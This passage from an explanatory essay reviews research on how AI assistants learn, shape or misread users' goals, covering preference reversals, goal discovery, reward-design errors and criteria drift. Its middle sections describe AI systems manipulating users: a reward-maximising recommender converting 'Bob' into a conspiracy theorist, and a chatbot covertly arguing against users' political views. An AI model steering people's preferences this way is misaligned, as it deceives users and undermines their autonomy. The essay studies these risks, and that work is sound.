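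The teacher has no such group and no say in most of these revisions. A developer's document sets out how an assistant should treat millions of people, but the assistant still has to find out what each of them wants. OpenAI's latest version includes several pages on using past conversations to do this without reading too much into them. For example, someone who asked for a quiet hotel on three business trips may have wanted to sleep before meetings, and may prefer a lively area on holiday.

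## Goals that form while the work is under way

An assistant can study every past conversation with the teacher and still not learn what they want from this holiday, because they may not have decided. Reward functions and reward models are both based on the assumption that someone already has a goal, which they can write down or reveal through their reactions. Some psychologists and design researchers think that people often start without a finished goal and form one by answering questions, comparing options and making things. If so, the completeness axiom fails because the teacher hasn't made up their mind about most of the holidays they could take.

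### Two questions, two answers

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Slovic argues that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, so their answer can depend on how the question is put. Slovic sides with the baseball umpire in a joke who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," rather than with the two umpires who say they call pitches as they see them or as they are.

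The classic evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They had 173 students choose between pairs of imaginary bets, such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

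On average, the safe bet pays $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. About an hour after choosing between the bets, the students imagined owning each one and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 of the students, or 73 percent, put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and then put a higher price on the safe bet, and 83 percent never did.

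Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting with the amount they could win and adjusting it downwards. The $16 prize therefore raises the price of the long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds matter more. The students rated the strength of their choices at 2.9 on average, on a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), so they weren't simply indifferent.

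Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two similar bets three times. His final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. When Lichtenstein asked, he said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. Someone who sticks to answers like these can lose money indefinitely. If the long shot is worth 550 points to him, he will pay that for it, swap it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sell the safe bet for 400. He is then 150 points poorer without having played either bet, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

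Reversals also happen with real money. In a later study in a Las Vegas casino, 87 percent of the gamblers who chose the safer bet in one pair asked a higher price for the riskier one. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, then listed 13 reasons why the effect might not matter to economics and designed experiments to test them, but the reversals persisted.

This doesn't show that people have no preferences. The bets in each pair were worth almost the same, and nobody would reverse a preference for Malta over a hospital. In another study that Slovic describes, nearly two thirds of reversals came from people overpricing the long shot, so perhaps they had a stable preference and were just bad at pricing it. But Slovic warns against assuming that the choices reflect true preferences and only the prices are wrong. Economists eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets through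 repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but the participants may have either discovered what they preferred or merely learned to be consistent.

A person who trains an AI system by picking the better of two plans is choosing, while one who scores each plan is doing something closer to pricing. Suppose the teacher picks a reliable hotel over one with a spectacular view and frequent power cuts, but gives the second one a higher score. Developers would get a different reward model depending on which kind of feedback they collected, and neither model would be obviously wrong.

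### Finding a goal by making something

People can also form a goal by reacting to attempts at it. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a language model for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft is formal, and the user dislikes it without knowing why. The assistant asks what tone they want, but they can't say. The user then finds a highly emotional draft too much and a toned-down version too distant. After seeing these, the user realises they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally restrained.

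Kim and colleagues draw on older research on design and writing. Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think as they work, wrote that designers come to understand a problem by trying out solutions. Linda Flower and John Hayes argued in their 1981 theory of writing that writers create a hierarchy of goals, from broad to specific. On this view, a failed draft can still be useful because it may show the writer what they were trying to do.

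Not every vague request should be treated this way. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems and distinguished three reasons a request might leave out a detail. The teacher may not care which seat they get on the plane. They may want a hotel with a lift and have forgotten to mention it, so the assistant should ask. Or they may have no view yet on whether to travel alone, but would accept some plans and reject others if they saw them. In this last case, asking "Alone or with company?" might not help, but showing them two sample weeks might.

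*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) tests an interface for writers in this last position. The system generates many drafts from one request and measures how the model's internal activity varies between them. It then turns the one to three largest differences into sliders, with labels such as "warmth". Sixteen people tried both the sliders and an ordinary prompt box. They found the sliders less demanding and valued the changes they offered, but 15 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for those changes.

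This is good evidence that people recognise improvements they wouldn't have requested. It can't show whether they already wanted a warmer letter or began to want one when they saw the slider. Some participants said the labels named something they had vaguely intended, while others had found an idea they couldn't have named. Because the sliders come from differences between one model's drafts, writers may never encounter a style the model doesn't produce, although they can add their own sliders.

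### A user who can only ask for what they have found

Kim and colleagues turned this account of writing into a formal model, and used it to train language models to help people find their goals. At turn t of a conversation, the user has a set of intents, Iₜ, and can voice only those. There is also a set R(Iₜ) of refinements, which are more specific wants that the user hasn't discovered but would adopt if they came up. A reply uncovers a refinement if it asks about it directly or shows something that satisfies it. The next set of intents is then

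Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ ∪ {refinements in R(Iₜ) that the reply uncovers}

where ∪ means that the two sets are combined.

Suppose someone asks for a poem with an animal in it, and the assistant writes about a dog. The user realises that they want a pet, though not necessarily a dog. They can now say so, and can go on to form more specific wants, such as a cat or an indoor scene. Asking "Should it be a pet?" would also have helped the user realise this, but asking "What kind of animal?" would not, because they couldn't yet answer it.

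In the model, people can also learn what they want from near misses. Poems about a wolf and an eagle don't satisfy "a pet", but each adds to a running score. Once the score passes a randomly chosen threshold, the want goes from undiscovered to emerging, and the user might say "maybe a smaller animal?" After more near misses, it becomes fully discovered.

Nobody can observe a real person's undiscovered wants, so Kim and colleagues trained their models with simulated users. They started from finished work, such as a short story. A language model listed the specific requirements that the story met, made them more general in several stages, and arranged them in a tree with "an animal" near the top and "a tabby cat" near the bottom. Another model played a user who began with only the most general wants. For each reply, the assistant earned

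reward = number of wants uncovered − length penalty

The penalty never exceeds 1, so a long reply that uncovers two wants still earns at least as much as a short one that uncovers one.

Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on stories, journalistic articles and drawings written as computer code. They first fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring conversations, then on comparisons between better and worse replies. They also trained some versions of Qwen with reinforcement learning on the reward itself. They tested each model in five-turn conversations based on 100 new pieces of work for each task. The discovery score below is the percentage of wants uncovered, excluding those that every model or no model uncovered. "Before" is the best comparison model for each task, and "after" is the best trained version.

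| Task | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The gains were modest, and Llama showed none in technical writing. Even the best models met less than two fifths of the most specific wants in their final work. When the researchers merely instructed Llama to help users discover what they wanted, its drawing score fell from 45.6 to 40.0, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the users couldn't answer. The same instruction raised Qwen's creative writing score from 35.2 to 39.0, because Qwen offered concrete options.

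The most successful version of Qwen switched between revising a single draft and offering alternatives. Without training, Qwen almost always kept revising a single draft, and after the first stage of training it offered alternatives too often. A person may have to settle on a broad goal, such as a pet, before they can find out that they want something more specific, such as a cat.

Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained version, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original and 72 percent for the version with instructions. Each group had about 25 people, so the gap between 84 and 80 percent is roughly one person. Participants also reached high satisfaction sooner with the trained version, and some said it had anticipated what they were thinking.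 Others found its suggestions overwhelming or standardised.

### Four kinds of missing preference

Most assistants have to do more than draft, because they act in a world that limits what the user can have. *ACCORD* (2026) presents a test in which AI agents shop online or book travel for simulated users. It covers four ways in which a preference can be missing or change:

- *Hard underspecification*: the user has a firm preference but doesn't mention it, such as a shoe size.
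- *Soft underspecification*: the user has an unstated preference but is flexible about it, so missing it costs only part of the credit.
- *Unachievable preference*: the user wants something that isn't available, such as a colour that is out of stock, and the agent has to negotiate an alternative.
- *Triggered preference*: the user forms the preference only when the agent mentions something. For example, a runner may not know that shoes can have carbon-fibre plates until they see a pair.

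The researchers tested five models on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. A score of 1 means the agent fully satisfied every preference of that kind. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the five models with standard prompting.

| Preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Hard underspecification | 0.71–0.80 | 0.66–0.88 |
| Soft underspecification | 0.87–0.93 | 0.78–0.95 |
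| Unachievable | 0.61–0.82 | 0.42–0.61 |
| Triggered | 0.09–0.23 | 0.38–0.66 |

Part of the high score for soft preferences comes from the partial credit. The very low score for triggered preferences in shopping may have to do with the number of products. The agent had to mention the right feature before the user would react to it, and the shop sold more than a million products, while a traveller had only about 14 options for each booking. *ACCORD* calls triggered preferences the hardest kind in both settings, but in travel, three of the five models did slightly worse on unachievable preferences.

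Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the five, satisfied every preference in about 26 percent of shopping tasks and 21 percent of travel tasks. In the shop, it took 23 actions on average but sent the user only about two messages. Instructing agents to consider what they were unsure about before each step didn't reliably help. Llama-3.1-70B asked so many questions that the share of travel tasks it finished fell from 96 to 23 percent. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer agents may well do better. But the difference between kinds of preference is easy to understand, because an agent can't ask for a preference the user hasn't formed yet, as it can for a shoe size.

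In both of these studies, however, the researchers decided what the user wanted before the conversation began. The runner's script already included a preference for carbon-fibre plates, with an instruction to reveal it only if the agent mentioned them. In Kim and colleagues' model, the user's wants form a tree. Assistants can uncover these wants in different orders, but if they uncover all of them, the user ends up with the same goal. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery rather than construction, so an assistant in their model can't lead a user to a want the user wasn't already disposed to have, though a real assistant might.

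### When the route decides the destination

A conversation that helps someone form a goal can also push them towards one goal rather than another. Suppose an assistant shows the teacher a packed beach resort and then a cottage by a lake. The teacher feels relieved by the cottage and concludes that they want quiet. If the assistant had instead shown them an isolated cabin and then a small town with a market, they might have concluded that they wanted company. Both pairs of proposals are reasonable, and in either case the teacher would feel they had learned something about themselves.

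In *The Boundaries of Automation*, Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases where interaction reveals a goal the person already had, refines a vague one, or constitutes a goal by changing what counts as success. For example, someone asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop, looks at several, and realises that they want a warm neighbourhood café. If the pictures changed their standard, a different series might have changed it differently. Fourati and colleagues call this path dependence, and predict that equally plausible sequences of proposals can lead people with similar starting points to different goals. They suggest experiments to test their theory but haven't run any.

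Fourati and colleagues mainly want to show that people will still need to take part in such work even if AI becomes extremely capable. One objection is that a very good system could predict which café design the person would end up wanting and draw it straight away. They reply that the person might reject it, because they haven't made the comparisons that would have led them to want it. The system could add a persuasive explanation, but the explanation would then take the place of those comparisons.

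This reply makes it harder to separate helping someone form a goal from persuading them to adopt one. Fourati and colleagues accept that an assistant can't help form a goal without influencing it. They reserve the word *manipulation* for influence that undermines the person's ability to notice, inspect, challenge or redirect it. They also warn that a system may lead many people to the same few goals by repeatedly suggesting the same few options.

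### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An assistant has a reason to steer people if its reward depends on preferences it can change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning to cover this case. In its model, the person's state of mind includes their beliefs, emotions and preferences and can change over time, and each state of mind has its own reward function. The system's actions can affect both the world and the person's state of mind.

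In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, then n exposures in a row have a total reward of

−100 + 100 × (n − 1) = 100 × (n − 2)

The total is −100 after one exposure, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that maximises Bob's ratings over three or more steps will therefore make him a conspiracy theorist, even if promoting conspiracies is not one of its goals. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time pursue much the same objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

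Using a different Bob as the judge doesn't solve the problem. If the final Bob judges the whole sequence, converting him is worthwhile after a single step, because he now approves of the first exposure too. Carroll and colleagues compare this to ordinary training on human preferences, where raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If the initial Bob judges everything, the system leaves him alone. But if the initial Bob already believes in conspiracies, the system would keep him that way, and even convert him back if he later changed his mind.

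We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the influence is bad. If Bob instead hated his first piano lesson and loved all the later ones, the ratings could be exactly the same, yet many people would be glad that someone had encouraged him. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when preferences change. Each could either lead to undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it often did nothing. They assumed that the system knew the person's preferences in every state of mind, so better knowledge of what people want wouldn't solve the problem.

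### Eight weeks of hints and one open argument

To test how easily a chatbot can steer people in practice, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they changed it for some participants so that, for the next eight weeks, it argued in passing against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot throughout, and some of these had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

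The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although the researchers detected a slight effect on a fuller, three-question scale. They measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so some of the 21-point shift may not have lasted.

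The covert chatbot had few chances to make its case. By the end, 40 percent of its users had never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even though the researchers had added economic news and conversation starters to encourage it. But limited exposure doesn't fully explain the chatbot's small effect, which was 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's views vary. If it came entirely from the 60 percent who were exposed, it would average 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06, among them, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. A few passing remarks seem to be much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

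This is more reassuring about chatbots that slip opinions into unrelated conversations than about an assistant that helps someone work out what they want, because such an assistant doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up. In an experiment closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. This moved their views by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

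All of these experiments measured opinions about public questions, not personal goals. The researchers chose basic income partly because they expected few people to have firm views on it. The teacher may know their own tastes better than they know economic policy, and will notice if they have a miserable week. But they may have no settled view on whether to spend the week alone. We can't tell from these experiments how far an assistant could sway the teacher.

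### Telling discovery from steering

One proposed test is whether the person endorses the goal later. If the teacher comes home wishing they had gone somewhere else, something probably went wrong. Endorsement is weaker evidence that things went well, since Bob also endorses what the system did to him. Fourati and colleagues note that people can adopt a system's suggestion and later experience it as their own preference. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers need to follow chatbot users over long periods, because gradual changes in their goals and beliefs may not show in any one session. Later endorsement would be more convincing if the person had spent time away from the assistant, or had tried alternatives that it didn't suggest.

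Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which every version of the person must consider the system at least as good as having no system. Suppose the teacher might become someone who loves quiet or someone who loves company, and both versions give staying at home 4 out of 10. The quiet version gives the lakeside cottage 8 and the market town 3, while the sociable version gives the reverse. Neither place passes, because one version would rather have stayed at home. A village with a good café, which both versions give 5, passes. The test protects the teacher from acquiring a goal that their other self would hate, but it also rules out the week that either version would most enjoy. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing.

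Another approach is to check whether different sequences of proposals lead to the same goal. If the teacher wants quiet whether they see resorts or cabins first, they probably wanted it already. In the preference reversal experiments, researchers similarly asked about the same bets in two ways. But the teacher can't have a second conversation as if the first hadn't happened, so researchers would have to assign similar people at random to different sequences and compare the goals they end up with. That could reveal steering across a group even if no one in it noticed, but the group may need to be large, since Velez and colleagues needed thousands of people to detect their small effect.

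Fourati and colleagues caution that path dependence doesn't by itself prove that interaction formed a goal, because people also change their minds for ordinary reasons. Agreement between routes doesn't rule this out either, since the assistant might steer everyone towards lakeside cottages whatever it shows them first. The comparison therefore also needs people who used a different assistant, or none.

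If the teacher had no preference between quiet and company, there is no earlier goal for these tests to recover. We can still ask whether the teacher was able to see and resist the assistant's influence, which is the criterion Fourati and colleagues use to separate influence from manipulation. Ram and colleagues found that AI systems rarely keep track of which parts of a goal came from the user and which from the system. A simple record might show that the teacher asked for somewhere green, and that the idea of going alone first appeared in the assistant's third proposal. The teacher could then reconsider going alone. The record wouldn't list the holidays the assistant never proposed, though these omissions may have influenced the teacher just as much.

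## Does writing a goal down make it clearer to the writer?

If the teacher wrote down what they wanted before the assistant proposed anything, they would at least know which ideas were theirs. Writing might also help them work out what they want, as Knox and colleagues suggested when they urged researchers working on driving to write their problems out in full. Most of the evidence is about the narrower skill of putting an existing goal into numbers, which even experts often do badly.

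### An agent that needs food and water

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 experts in reinforcement learning how they had designed their most recent reward function, and 92 percent said they had used trial and error. The researchers also watched 30 people design a reward for a small game called Hungry Thirsty. All 30 had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research, and more than half were doctoral students.

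The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. At every step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go back to the water. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

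Participants had an hour to choose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They also chose a learning algorithm and its settings, trained agents and revised their choices. A reward of 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the goal directly, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of participants added something to guide the agent, such as a reward for not being thirsty.

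Sixteen of the 30 participants, or 53 percent, submitted a reward that didn't encode the task. An agent that maximised one of these rewards perfectly would go hungry more than it needed to. Booth and colleagues checked this by calculating the best policy for each reward, so a weak learning algorithm didn't cause the failures. Many of the failures appeared only in the harder layouts. 83 percent of the rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47 percent worked when they were in opposite corners. Participants needed one reward that suited every layout, but each agent they trained was in only one layout.

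### Sensible scores that add up to the wrong goal

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was the best situation, so it should get the maximum, and that being both was the worst. They also thought that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This produced the following rewards:

| Situation | Participant's reward | Reward that matches the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
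| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

To see what goes wrong, suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller of the two grids that participants used. Suppose also that the agent always gets thirsty after eating for ten steps. A round trip then takes 28 steps. The agent walks to the food hungry but not thirsty, eats, and walks back both hungry and thirsty, which earns

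9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 3.7

If the agent stays at the water and keeps drinking for those 28 steps, it earns 28 × 0.3 = 8.4. It earns more by never eating, even though the goal was to eat. Under the reward that matches the goal, the trip earns 10 and staying at the water earns 0.

In the real game, the agent becomes thirsty at random, but the result is the same. Booth and colleagues found that the best policy under this participant's reward is to drink forever.

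The participant had judged how good each situation was, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. So a small reward for a tolerable situation is dangerous if the agent can stay there indefinitely. From what participants said as they worked, Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent had scored situations by how good they were, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards accumulate. The driving reward that made a one-in-six risk of crashing acceptable had a similar fault, since its numbers were in a sensible order but led to a bad choice.

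Knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. One participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect rewards at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function they submitted gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

People who give an agent feedback instead of writing a reward can be similarly short-sighted. Booth and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which Knox and Stone found this among non-experts who trained agents. The problem may come more from putting numbers on single steps than from writing the numbers in advance.

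### Learning about the algorithm instead of the goal

Participants tried about four rewards each on average, and some abandoned a good one. Of the 22 who tried several and submitted a reward that worked in the easiest layout, 15 (68 percent) had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that led to 138,092 steps without hunger over 5,000 games and submitted one that led to 1,031 with the same algorithm.

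Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*. A reward is overfitted if it suits the algorithm and settings its designer tested it with but does worse than another reward with others. The 68 percent figure is a little weaker as evidence of overfitting than it seems, because the researchers didn't check whether each final reward worked better with the participant's own algorithm. Some people may have picked a reward that was worse there too.

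The researchers' simulations are more convincing. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. When they changed the discount γ from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with the old one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A designer who adjusts a reward until the agent behaves well may therefore learn more about the algorithm than about the goal. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to state the problem and another to help the algorithm learn.

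### What a test of clarity would need

The researchers had told participants the goal and how they would measure it, so everyone in this experiment knew what the agent should do. They failed when they expressed that goal badly as a reward. Half the participants pointed out a mistake in their reward before changing it. One realised, for example, that they were penalising the agent too heavily for being hungry and thirsty, because it would incur that penalty on its way back to the water. These participants corrected their numbers but still wanted the agent to eat.

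The experiment therefore shows that a person can have a clear goal and write it down badly, but not whether writing can make an unclear goal clearer. Testing that would require people whose goals are still unclear, such as 300 teachers who have a week off and haven't decided how to spend it. Researchers could give each teacher half an hour, asking 100 to write a rubric, 100 to choose between pairs of plans, and 100 just to think about the week. Without the last group, we couldn't separate the effect of writing from the effect of spending half an hour on the question.

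All 300 participants would then choose between plans they hadn't seen before, once that day and again a week later. If writing makes goals clearer, the writers' choices should contradict each other less and change less over the week. The researchers would also have to ask people how they felt about the holidays they took, because someone who has written "quiet matters most" may choose consistently out of stubbornness. They couldn't judge clarity by the quality of the rubric, because someone who knows exactly what they want may still write a muddled one.

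### Showing designers where their numbers disagree with a person

Researchers have tested something more modest, which is whether designers do better when they can see what their numbers imply. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a measure called the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is a record of what an agent did from start to finish. A person ranks several trajectories, the reward function ranks the same ones by their total reward, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree. If there are no ties, it is

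(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 means complete disagreement. The researchers apply the coefficient to the self-driving car whose reward ranks a trip with a one-in-ten chance of a crash above staying parked. They compare a safe trip, the risky trip, staying parked and a certain crash, which makes six pairs. The reward's ranking differs from a sensible passenger's only on whether the risky trip is better than staying parked, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. The score is fairly high even though the reward would send people out in a dangerous car, because the coefficient counts every pair equally, however much is at stake.

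In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Most of the rewards were based on ones that people had written for Booth and colleagues' experiment. The practitioners could always consult a ranking of 12 recorded games, which they understood to be a domain expert's. Each of them worked in three conditions: with only the two rewards, with each reward's coefficient as well, and with the coefficients and a diagram comparing the rankings.

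| What participants saw | Better reward chosen | Mental workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and diagram | 95% | 1.83 |

With only the rewards to go on, six of the 11 participants did no better than guessing, which would have been right half the time. This counts against the argument that anyone can read a written goal and work out which behaviour would score well, since the participants were reinforcement learning researchers and had only four numbers to read. Three participants did get every choice right without help, although one of them complained that it was very hard to look at a reward function and "guess what will happen". The task also tested more than reading, because the "better" reward was the one that trained better agents, which depends partly on how quickly an algorithm learns from it.

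Someone has to rank the trajectories before the coefficient can be calculated. The researchers generated their "expert" ranking from the number of steps without hunger, so no expert had to spend time on it.

A year later, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to set a reward function's eight weights themselves. The task was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. One of the researchers played the domain expert and picked the better clip in 148 pairs. Participants watched 15 of the pairs to learn what the expert liked. As they adjusted the weights, all 11 could see the total reward each clip would get, and six also saw the coefficient.

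Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20 percent if not. Workload was also about 30 percent lower with the coefficient. But the groups were tiny. For the five people who didn't see the coefficient, the 20 percent average and reported standard error of 20 points imply that roughly one person's reward worked perfectly and the other four failed. One more success in that group would have nearly halved the gap. Participants who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those who didn't, and their rewards were much worse than the simulation's standard one, which led to a landing on the pad every time.

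The researchers also had an algorithm learn the eight weights directly from the expert's 148 choices. Its rewards led to successful landings 70 percent of the time, about as good as the rewards people tuned with the coefficient and significantly better than the ones they tuned without it. If someone can already tell good behaviour from bad, having a person turn those judgments into weights may be a waste of time. People still had to decide which eight things the reward should measure.

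In both studies, participants were translating someone else's preferences. The teacher could use the coefficient to check their rubric against their own preferences. Suppose the rubric ranks a busy resort above a quiet cottage, but the teacher would rather have the cottage. The coefficient would reveal the conflict, but not which ranking to trust. The teacher might correct the rubric, or might decide that a pretty photograph had swayed them and that the rubric was right.

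Some people settle such conflicts by changing their judgments. In *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), 15 practitioners wrote criteria for an AI judge, compared its verdicts with their own, and revised until they were satisfied. Some made their criteria more specific or more general, while others changed their own verdicts. So when a person and an AI judge end up agreeing, it may be because the person changed the criteria or because they changed their own judgments.

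### Needing criteria to grade and grades to find criteria

People who write criteria for language models often don't have a settled standard to put into words. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use a tool for checking a model's output automatically. The model picked out the names of people, companies and other entities in 100 tweets. Developers could write their own criteria or accept suggestions. They then graded some outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

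The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but they only found out what their criteria were by grading. Shankar and colleagues coined the term criteria drift for the way criteria changed during this process. Developers wanted to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two developers started with the rule that every entity should be a proper noun and rejected any output that broke it. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

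In another case, grading showed that a criterion had never been clear. All nine developers had a rule against hashtags in the output. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all, while another wanted the model to list Nike without the symbol. Writing the rule down had hidden this ambiguity because the sentence looked complete. Both developers got the same automatic check, which looked for the symbol and suited only the second developer. The first could say what they had meant only after grading several outputs.

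Changing standards also made the grades less reliable. One developer twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad. Training a system on such grades would teach it a standard the grader had already abandoned.

These sessions lasted little more than an hour, so the criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the criteria changed in response to particular outputs, and new outputs will keep arriving. They compare this to the way courts keep working out what a law means as new cases come in. But the developers were also working on a task the researchers had supplied, and people probably have firmer standards for products they have worked on for months than for a stranger's tweets.

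### Learning a standard or fitting the examples

When the two developers went from "all" to "most", they may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what this model could manage. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, raise this doubt about criteria drift in general. They compare it to overfitting, where a system fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. People can fit their criteria to the outputs they happened to see, much as designers can fit a reward to the algorithm they happened to use.

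The study involved five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor. Participants read a request to a language model, such as one in which someone with Crohn's disease asked for dietary advice, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three answers from different models and added to or revised their criteria.

The experts could write a lot before they saw any answers, so writing first worked well for people with this kind of training. One dietitian specified that a recommended cereal should provide less than 20 percent of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10 percent for fibre and for protein.

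Some of what they added later was also clearly useful. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled both out. The dietitian had probably always disapproved of the paleo diet and hadn't thought to say so, just as people don't think to mention the vase. Reading three answers is unlikely to have changed the dietitian's opinion of it.

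Other added criteria look more like they were fitted to the answers. Before seeing the answers, none of the experts wrote a criterion about visual formatting. Afterwards, the dietitians wrote an average of 1.4 such criteria and the teachers 1.8, often praising lists or headings they had just seen. Experts, lay users and five language models that did the same exercise all began to write criteria about features already in the answers. If everyone's standards move towards the same three examples, those examples may account for much of the change.

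Szymanski and colleagues didn't test anyone's criteria on new answers, so they can't tell how much of the change came from fitting the criteria to the answers already seen. They also had no group that spent the extra time thinking without seeing any answers, so some of the additions might have come anyway. A follow-up could ask the dietitians to judge new answers from other models. If a dietitian's revised criteria predicted those judgments better than the original ones did, the dietitian had learned something about their own standards, but if they did worse, the revisions had mostly described the first three answers.

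The two studies lead to opposite advice. One of the developers told Shankar and colleagues that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before writing criteria, whereas Szymanski and colleagues want experts to write theirs before seeing any. Both could be right. Dietitians have professional standards that a well-presented answer might distract them from, but the developers had no standards for extracting names from tweets until they had looked at some. The teacher planning a week off probably already has standards for price but needs to see examples before forming any for company. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that systems show people varied tasks, so that their criteria don't become too specific to one.

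### Finding the faults in a rubric by using it

A person who has written a rubric can also test and revise it. Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026), in *iRULER*, built a tool for this. The tool grades the user's rubric against a "rubric of rubrics", which covers whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct, and the wording is descriptive. A language model then applies the user's rubric to a piece of writing.

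In one experiment, 36 people each wrote two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. A third received a score and general comments, and another third received a separate score for each criterion in the rubric of rubrics. The rest used the full tool, which also explained why a rubric hadn't earned a higher score and offered an improved version.

| Feedback on the rubric | Final score out of 100 |
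|---|---|
| Overall score and comments | 78.4 |
| Score for each criterion | 79.7 |
| Explanations and improved versions | 86.3 |

This is weak evidence that people got better at saying what they wanted. A language model gave the final scores using the same rubric for judging rubrics that had guided the feedback. Users of the full tool could also replace their whole rubric with the model's version in one click, and a rubric can score highly without describing what its user wants. Bai and colleagues showed that the model's scores for essays agreed well with those of two English tutors, but they didn't check its scores for rubrics this way.

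In a smaller but more relevant study, six people each wrote a rubric, used it to grade and revise a text, and then changed the rubric as often as they liked. They did this once for an advertisement and once for a kind of writing they chose, such as science fiction or lateral thinking puzzles. They went through 1.9 rounds of revision on average, and their rubrics gained 7.5 points.

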